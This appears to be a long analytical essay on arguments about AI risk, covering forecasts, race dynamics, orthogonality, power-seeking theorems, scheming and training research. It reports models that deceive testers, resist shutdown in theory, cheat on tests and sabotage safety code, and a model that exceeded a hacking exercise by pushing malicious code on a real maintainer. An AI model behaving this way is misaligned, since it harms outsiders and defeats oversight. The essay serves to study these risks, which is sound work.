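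The extremes in his list fit that view. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks in the US economy and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumes this saves an average of 27 percent in labour costs on each task, and expects productivity to rise by at most 0.71 percent over the decade. In a model from Epoch AI, AI automates most tasks within two decades and the world economy grows by 30 percent a year, although the model's lead author does not expect such growth in the US over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the range with which jobs AI can automate.

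But only the first of Acemoglu's percentages is mainly about ML. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula with their own reading of the evidence for each input, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his. So people who use the same formula can still disagree widely about what companies will find worth automating.

Karger and colleagues measured the two kinds of disagreement by decomposing the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If we repeatedly picked a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from the range that forecaster considers possible, the growth rates would vary for four reasons. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, each reason accounts for the following share of the variance.

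| Why the growth rates vary | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster is unsure about growth even within a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Forecasters expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Forecasters give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 98 percent of the disagreement between economists is about how AI of a given ability would affect growth. Disagreement about which AI capability scenario will happen accounts for 0.3 percent of the total variance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) repeats a summary that attributes 5.2 percent to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that 5.2 percent is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will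 happen.

The result, which seems to leave ML researchers with little to contribute, depends on how much difference the economists think rapid progress would make. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. For this pair, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is makes up 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects makes up only 3 percent.

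The answer reverses because the variance from disagreement about which scenario will occur grows with the square of the difference in growth between scenarios. The economists surveyed put that difference at about one percentage point. If it were about seven points and nothing else changed, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large. Cunningham's conclusion may therefore be correct for people who agree that highly capable AI would transform the economy. Most of the economists surveyed do not expect that, so new evidence about AI's abilities would change their growth forecasts only slightly.

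Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different capabilities, because each scenario combines office work with robotics. Some of the 16.1 percent could therefore be disagreement about AI. They think the effect is small because the participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

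The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which is likelier as disagreement about effects. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so separating them would probably reclassify no more than one or two percent of the variance.

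GDP growth is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. An AI system could wreck a power grid while the economy grows at 2 percent, and growth could reach 15 percent with humans still in control. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some economists mentioned existential risk, social collapse or war as possible outcomes of rapid progress. Their growth forecasts may include a small allowance for such events, but nobody can tell from the median of 3.3 percent how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

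### Why a developer might release a system it doubts

Slow diffusion helps people correct mistakes only if developers use the extra time. The race argument is that competition will stop them from using it. Each developer might prefer that everyone test thoroughly, but still release early for fear that a rival will.

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and can release it now or wait until it is safe. If both make the same choice, they split a market worth 10. If only one releases now, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each early release has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident, which costs the developer responsible 20 and the other developer 10, because customers and regulators turn against the whole industry. The expected cost of an early release is 2 for the developer that makes it and 1 for the other. The numbers are invented. In the table, A's result comes first.

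| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **A releases now** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had waited.

ML researchers can supply one of the most important numbers, the chance of an accident. If they estimate from tests that it is 20 percent, the expected loss to the developer responsible rises to 4. If B waits, A then gets 4 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Both developers would therefore wait out of self-interest. Waiting becomes the better choice once the estimated chance exceeds 15 percent, so a modest improvement in safety testing could end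 this race without any agreement or law.

The other numbers come mostly from outside ML. Customers decide how much being first is worth, though it would be worth much more if AI could rapidly speed up its own development, because a short lead might then become a long one. Courts and regulators decide how much an accident costs the developer responsible. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, and a developer may ignore it too. An existential catastrophe would be an immense loss for the developer as well, so people would knowingly risk one only if they thought the chance was tiny or expected a rival to take the risk anyway.

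Uncertainty makes the race more dangerous. If ten developers honestly estimate the chance of an accident and their answers scatter around 20 percent, the one with the lowest estimate may arrive at 10 percent and release its system. Adding competitors makes such an error more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a 2016 model that the danger can increase when more teams compete, or when teams know more about one another's progress.

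Real companies make such decisions repeatedly, and the consequences of a failure can be severe. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while its rival Waymo kept expanding. Races are weaker in industries where accidents are visible and regulators can quickly tell who caused them. A misaligned AI system might cause damage that is much harder to trace.

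### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a small test of the race argument. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required for the work it covers. In November, OpenAI reported that it had again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

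During that second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

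These decisions do not fit the table's first set of numbers, because OpenAI accepted delays while its main rival carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its safeguards already prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. But the decisions do fit a version of the game in which accidents are likely or damaging. OpenAI had just had a very public accident, and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Self-interest may therefore explain OpenAI's caution just as well as conscience does.

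The delays were also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of announcing the first pause, and two more models later that month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so shelving its predecessor delayed the company by about a month. Outsiders also know only about the decisions that companies announce, so they cannot count the doubtful models that a company released after deciding that they barely met its standards.

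OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended heavily on ML expertise, since the company could not have acted on deception that its testers had failed to find. The company itself had to judge how much deception was too much. Future restraint depends on whether tests and monitoring keep working as models improve, which is uncertain. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal them.

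One company's caution is weak evidence against Carlsmith's premises, which require only that some developer release a dangerous system. If ten developers each have a model that may be unsafe, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding it back, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 percent. The leading companies have signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios, but as of August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

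## Whether intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their goals

Even if a developer releases a highly capable system that nobody has shown to be safe, Carlsmith's argument still requires a reason to think the system will seek power. Few developers would build a power-seeking system on purpose, so the reason must apply to systems built for other purposes. Philosophers have offered two general claims: a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, and power would help with almost any goal. Anyone can examine these claims without training a neural network. But they aren't enough to predict what a trained model will do, because they are about agents in general and a particular model may not be the kind of agent they describe.

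### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals. Final goals are those an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on an island, or calculating the digits of pi, as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

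The main reason to believe the thesis is that searching for good plans works in much the same way whatever the goal. If a programmer reversed the scoring in a chess program, the program would search just as efficiently for losing moves.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. But he also writes that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This prediction about engineering was more natural in 2012, when people could imagine programmers writing the goal in by hand. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody knows how to make calculating the digits of pi such a model's only goal.

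*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the orthogonality thesis as a mere possibility and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong closes part of this gap by arguing that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. His argument doesn't settle which goals they will actually give it. But the possibility alone is enough to answer someone who thinks that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would be too wise to do harm.

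### Whether a superintelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

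They argue that intelligence in the first premise has to mean general intelligence, the all-round ability that people have, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They compare the first kind to a general and the second to a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

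Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, vastly improved version of a Go program. Existing Go programs play better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, the improved program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that can take such a broad view could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence makes both premises true. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

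The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider whether other things matter more than Go, but it would have to compare goals by the only standard it has, the number of games it wins. Switching to another goal would usually mean winning fewer games, so it would keep its current goal. On this view, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström does describe an exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip a paperclip-maximising machine makes, but offers to preserve a mountain of them if the machine adopts a new goal. The machine accepts because that leads to more paperclips.

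Häggström acknowledges that this reply depends on a view about morality. It would fail if three disputed claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which these claims together would rule out.

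*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* attacks the thesis from this direction and gives moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist, about an 85 percent chance. Moral realism is the first of Häggström's three claims. If each of the other two had a 50 percent chance given the claims before it, the chance of all three would be about 21 percent. Bostrom also argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack some other faculty needed to understand them. And moral truths might not protect people. If the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace humans with something that feels more pleasure.

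Häggström seems right that an agent could be capable of questioning its goal without ever changing it, which is enough to answer the charge of equivocation. But he pictures an agent with one clear final goal that it knows, like a program with a written objective. He acknowledges that people are not like that, and attributes much of our flexibility to confusion about what we want. Trained models might resemble either such an agent or people. No experiment can show whether moral truths exist, but ML researchers can test whether a model that explains a moral principle correctly also follows it when doing so makes a task harder.

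### From useful to pursued

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

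Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine would continue if checking had no downside and it had no better use for the resources. Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might not seek more intelligence or resources. For example, an agent that can rely on expert advice may not need to become more intelligent, and one with equally strong rivals may have to give up too much to expand.

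The step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will pursue power" is where critics concentrate. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

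- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the last of these. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several aims could likewise want power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

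### Three chances in four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such intuitions with proofs. An example simpler than any in their paper shows the idea. A machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. We don't know its goal, so we treat the values it places on the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on leads to n outcomes, the probability is n / (n + 1).

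Turner and colleagues take any assignment of values to outcomes and consider every way of shuffling those values, so they do not have to assume a particular distribution. If three of four outcomes require staying on, for example, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them four different values give the highest value to one of those three. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with the right kind of symmetry, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of lasting outcomes as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most ways of scoring the game therefore reward staying alive, including many unlike its real scoring.

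The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent's goal is a number attached to each state, called its reward, and the agent follows the best possible policy for getting reward.
- The agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time, so anything that happens only briefly makes no difference.
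- Shutdown is permanent, and the agent could instead reach other states and remain in them.
- "Most" goals means most shuffles of the rewards, with every shuffle counting equally.

Changing the small example shows how much depends on such conditions. The last row simply assumes that training has succeeded.

| Change to the example | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Staying on leads to 99 outcomes instead of three | 99% |
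| Chance picks among the three outcomes, and the machine cannot choose | 50%, if values are spread symmetrically |
| The machine must first pass through a waiting state, and it cares only about its next step | 50% |
| The machine always values the three outcomes equally | 50% |
| Training has made the machine value shutdown above everything else whenever its operators ask for it | 0% |

A mathematician who knows nothing about AI can check that each figure in the table follows from its assumptions. Finding out which row, if any, comes close to describing the model requires studying the model itself.

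The theorem is also about a narrower kind of power than the everyday one. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as how well it could do from there on average across a range of goals. The action that gives an agent more power in this sense need not be the best choice. In one small environment in their appendix, that action is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

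### What random desires favour

Gallow concedes a lot to Bostrom. He asks what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would probably do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that the values she places on possible worlds are independent of one another. Each value has the same average and is as likely to be above it by any given amount as below it by that amount. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either option in a single decision between two.

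The third row of the table shows why that is consistent with the three-in-four result. If Sia has no further choices to make, staying on gives her a mixture of outcomes, and she is as likely to prefer shutdown to that mixture as the reverse. Staying on has an advantage only when she can choose among the outcomes later.

Gallow finds three biases in what Sia will choose. One is a bias towards options that leave less to chance, which can be small. In his example with three options, her probabilities of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent instead of a third each. Another is a bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will lead her to take the first prize. If she values the three possible results independently and draws each value from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better option two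 times in three.

The remaining bias, which can be large, is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Under similar assumptions, waiting on the first day is best nine times in ten. But this bias is not a desire to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, choose again. At the start, she is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices and her desires are drawn at random, with no tendency to make death worse than any other outcome.

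He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

An obvious reply is that real goals are not random in this way. An agent that likes paperclips values a million of them about as much as a million and one, whereas Sia's desires for the two amounts are unrelated. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow answered such criticism by asking which distribution he should use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, given the orthogonality thesis. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from that thesis alone, because it gives no reason to favour one set of goals over another.

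Gallow's result is less reassuring about the AI that people build. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would find more resources useful in nearly every situation, and random draws almost never produce a goal with so much structure. The bias towards acquiring resources could be far stronger than Gallow calculates if training tends to produce open-ended goals like this one, or weaker if it produces modest goals that end with the task. Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

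### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad makes five complaints about power-seeking theorems:

- They often prove something weaker than the argument needs, such as that agents will keep their options open.
- They treat an AI as clever enough to defeat humanity but model its mind as a simple reinforcement learner.
- They ignore the choices of the people who design it.
- Some of the dangers they describe have easy technical fixes.
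- They consider agents with little or no moral understanding or motivation.

The complaint about designers is the most damaging to the shuffling argument, because developers do not pick a reward function by shuffling numbers. The share of shuffles that favour staying on is therefore not the chance that a real system will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suggest that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't show it. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

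The objection about simple models is weaker. A theorem about the best policy for a given reward does not depend on how the agent finds that policy, so an agent with a rich inner life could satisfy the conditions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many agents that don't follow the best policy, provided that the same way of making decisions can serve many different goals. This makes perfect rationality less important, but it does not show which goals developers' systems will end up having.

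The small example also shows how much moral motivation matters. Suppose the four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying on would mean harming people, which the machine counts as a loss of 0.5. Staying on is then best only 27 percent of the time, instead of 75 percent. Even with unlimited outcomes, the chance could not exceed 50 percent. If the machine counts the harm as a loss of 1 or more, it never resists shutdown.

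Thorstad's more recent paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two ways this protection could fail. The machine might give almost no weight to people losing control, or it might value some other goal so highly that this loss hardly counts, as would happen if the four values ranged from 0 to 1,000. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to expect failures this severe. Defenders can answer that even a small chance of either failure would matter if the system were powerful enough. But they would then need evidence about how training shapes a model's concern for people, which a theorem about arbitrary goals cannot provide.

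Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses decision theory to study the question and takes a position between the two camps. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim might be of limited use for predicting what agents will do.

### Where each side steps into machine learning

Philosophers still dispute the inference itself. Häggström and Gallow both think that an agent will often have good reason to keep its goals, whereas *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require it to. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. ML researchers have no special authority on what rationality requires, but they can test whether a particular model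 resists attempts to change its goals. If it does, its developers have a problem whether or not the resistance is rational.

People who are worried about AI sometimes move from the inference to the prediction without such evidence. After presenting their theorem, Turner and colleagues write that a hypothetical type of real-world agent "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". A reader could easily take this as a forecast about AI products, but they also warn that trained systems rarely follow the best policy, that most real tasks do not let an agent see everything relevant, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

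Sceptics also argue from the behaviour of existing systems, but to the opposite conclusion. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad considers a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would consider doing this if it were a superintelligent computer with the same aim. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also argues that systems become less likely to learn the wrong goal as they become more capable and train in more varied situations, and that the known examples of this failure mostly involve very simple systems.

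The chatbot's answer is good evidence against the old fear that an AI would take instructions literally because it could not understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face even though models of that generation can readily explain why hacking is wrong. Finding out whether more capable models learn the wrong goals less often takes experiments on trained models, and a philosopher cannot do it by talking to a chatbot or proving a theorem.

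Those experiments would need to establish whether a model pursues the same goals from one task to the next, and whether its goals extend to what happens after a task ends. METR's time horizons measure neither, because an agent might work competently for a week without having any goal that depends on staying switched on afterwards. If researchers found that a model had no lasting goals, the theorem would still be true but would not apply to that model. Equally, if the proof contained a mistake, a model that had already learned to resist shutdown would still resist it.

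## What goals training gives a model

Whether a model has goals that last beyond its current task, and what those goals are, depends on what training has done to its weights. The answer largely determines whether Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty is true. ML researchers have more authority on this question than anyone else, but their answers may still be unreliable, because anyone, including them, may not yet be able to answer it well.

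### Why good behaviour in training may not last

In reinforcement learning, the scores depend only on what the model does in the situations that come up during training. Two rules that produce the same actions in all of those situations earn the same scores, however differently they would work out elsewhere. Which rule the network learns then depends on something else, such as which is easier to build up through small changes to the weights. Developers cannot tell from the training results which rule the model has learned. They find out when it meets a situation in which the two rules produce different actions.

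In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level, jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent still jumped over obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something its developers did not intend. An agent that had lost its ability to jump would have been less worrying, because it could have done less.

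Langosco and colleagues had to change only a couple of percent of the training levels. When they put the coin in a random place in those levels, the agent mostly learned to go for it. An agent that simply went right could now miss the reward, so the scores distinguished going for the coin from going right. But someone first had to notice that the two rules had coincided, which is easy in a game with one coin and one direction of travel. Nobody can list all the rules that happen to agree on the training data of a model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates a computer.

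### Counting the goals a model might have

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers a harder case. A schemer, in his sense, is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A model that wanted only paperclips, and understood that it was in training, would have a reason to please its trainers so that they did not change it. By instrumental convergence, so would a model with almost any other long-term goal. One argument for taking schemers seriously counts the possibilities:

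1. Models with a very wide range of long-term goals would score well in training, because they would scheme.
2. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, close to what the scores reward.
3. So among the possible models that score well, more are schemers than not.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Steps 1 and 2 are about which goals would lead to high scores, and step 3 compares how many there are of each kind. Step 4 draws a conclusion about probability from that comparison. This inference works only if training picks among high-scoring models without much regard for their kind, and whether it does is a machine learning question.

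Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. There are far more ways for a network to memorise its training examples than to learn a general pattern, because a network that has only memorised can respond to new data in any way, while one that has learned the pattern must give specific answers. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that only memorise, but it usually doesn't.

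One example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to fill in the remaining sums has about 430 million digits. Only one of those ways is entirely correct. Anyone who gave them all equal probability would expect the network to fail on nearly every new sum, yet networks trained like this do generalise. Networks that fail to generalise also exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made some that did almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and found that their weights were close to those of networks that generalised well. In the same experiment, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data.

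Belrose and Pope criticize the use of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, anyone can make the chance of any event 50 percent by dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't". Belrose and Pope put the chance that schemers will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

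In the discussion under the essay, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that counting weight settings gives a different answer from counting rules, because simple rules correspond to more settings. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 rules fit the training data, and that a million weight settings produce the intended rule while ten produce each of the others. Counting rules gives the intended rule a 0.1 percent chance, while counting settings gives it a 99 percent chance. Counting is therefore compatible with the success of ML if one counts the right things. Only research on training can show which things to count, and training does not pick weight settings at random either.

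Carlsmith replied that he relies mainly on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids them. He compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob ate on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Chinese is the sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes. The same reasoning would suggest that Bob went to the cinema in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses. If he went golfing instead, that is little evidence about where he ate, whereas evidence that he seeks out Mexican food would change the guess. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favours would likewise make the counting matter much less, but he asks critics to name the property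 that training favours and to show that schemers lack it.

The parody refutes the strict argument, since training clearly does not choose at random among everything that fits. The parody gives much less support to a figure of 0.1 percent. Researchers know that training avoids networks that have memorised their sums because such networks fail when tested on new ones. A capable schemer would pass those tests, because passing them serves its goal. It is also consistent in a sense, since it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. But a schemer needs a long-term goal and must spend effort working out how to appear helpful, and Carlsmith agrees that the extra effort makes scheming less likely.

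Belrose and Pope also doubt that training puts a goal inside a model. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. The two are usually the same in the frog's surroundings, and Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about which one it is aiming at. On this view, a model has habits that different situations set off, and people describe some of those habits as goals. That may well be right, but a model could still behave in unintended ways in new situations. Seeking the coin and going right differed only in behaviour, and the difference appeared when Langosco's team moved the coin. Belrose and Pope themselves call it an open question which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

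### When narrow training changes the whole model

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found, by accident, that a small amount of training can change how a model behaves on subjects far from that training. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

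In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not turn hostile, so the code itself was not the cause. A plausible explanation for the original result is that pre-training on human writing had taught the model to imitate many kinds of people, and the easiest way to produce harmful code for an unsuspecting user was to act like a malicious person in general. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity that fits this explanation. They could raise or lower the misalignment by changing the strength of the pattern, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

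Later that year Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tests where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also started misbehaving on other tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12 percent of the time. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread to other tasks. Both versions earned their scores by cheating but produced different models, which is the CoinRun problem in a modern system.

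These results don't neatly fit either side of the counting dispute. The models turned into something like villains from human fiction, as one would expect if training builds on patterns in human writing, rather than acquiring arbitrary goals like making paperclips. Many of them also stated their hostile views openly, which a schemer would not do. But hardly anyone had predicted that insecure code would have this effect, even though ML researchers could explain the result within months and even reverse it.

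### The AI Security Institute's investigation

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards used in Anthropic's general products. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

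In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a made-up character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the fault lay in the model's knowledge more than in its goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned the model to the point just before the attack, this time in a simulation without internet access, and added up to 16 clarifications to its notes. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They asked the model about its situation in some runs and let it carry on with the task in others.

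After about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it mostly stopped, but it continued in three of 25 runs. Ignorance cannot explain the continued attacks, since the model could give the right answer when asked.

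Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern a form of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison. One argument was that web pages had dates in 2026, even though the year was 2026. They found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, which would have required the model to stop. Their hypothesis is that training rewarded finished tasks and so favoured whatever reasoning allowed a task to continue. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within its limits" may have coincided in training, much as the coin and the right-hand edge did. They could not check this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so even outside experts with the necessary skill may depend on a company for the evidence.

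They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind, several times each. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
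| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
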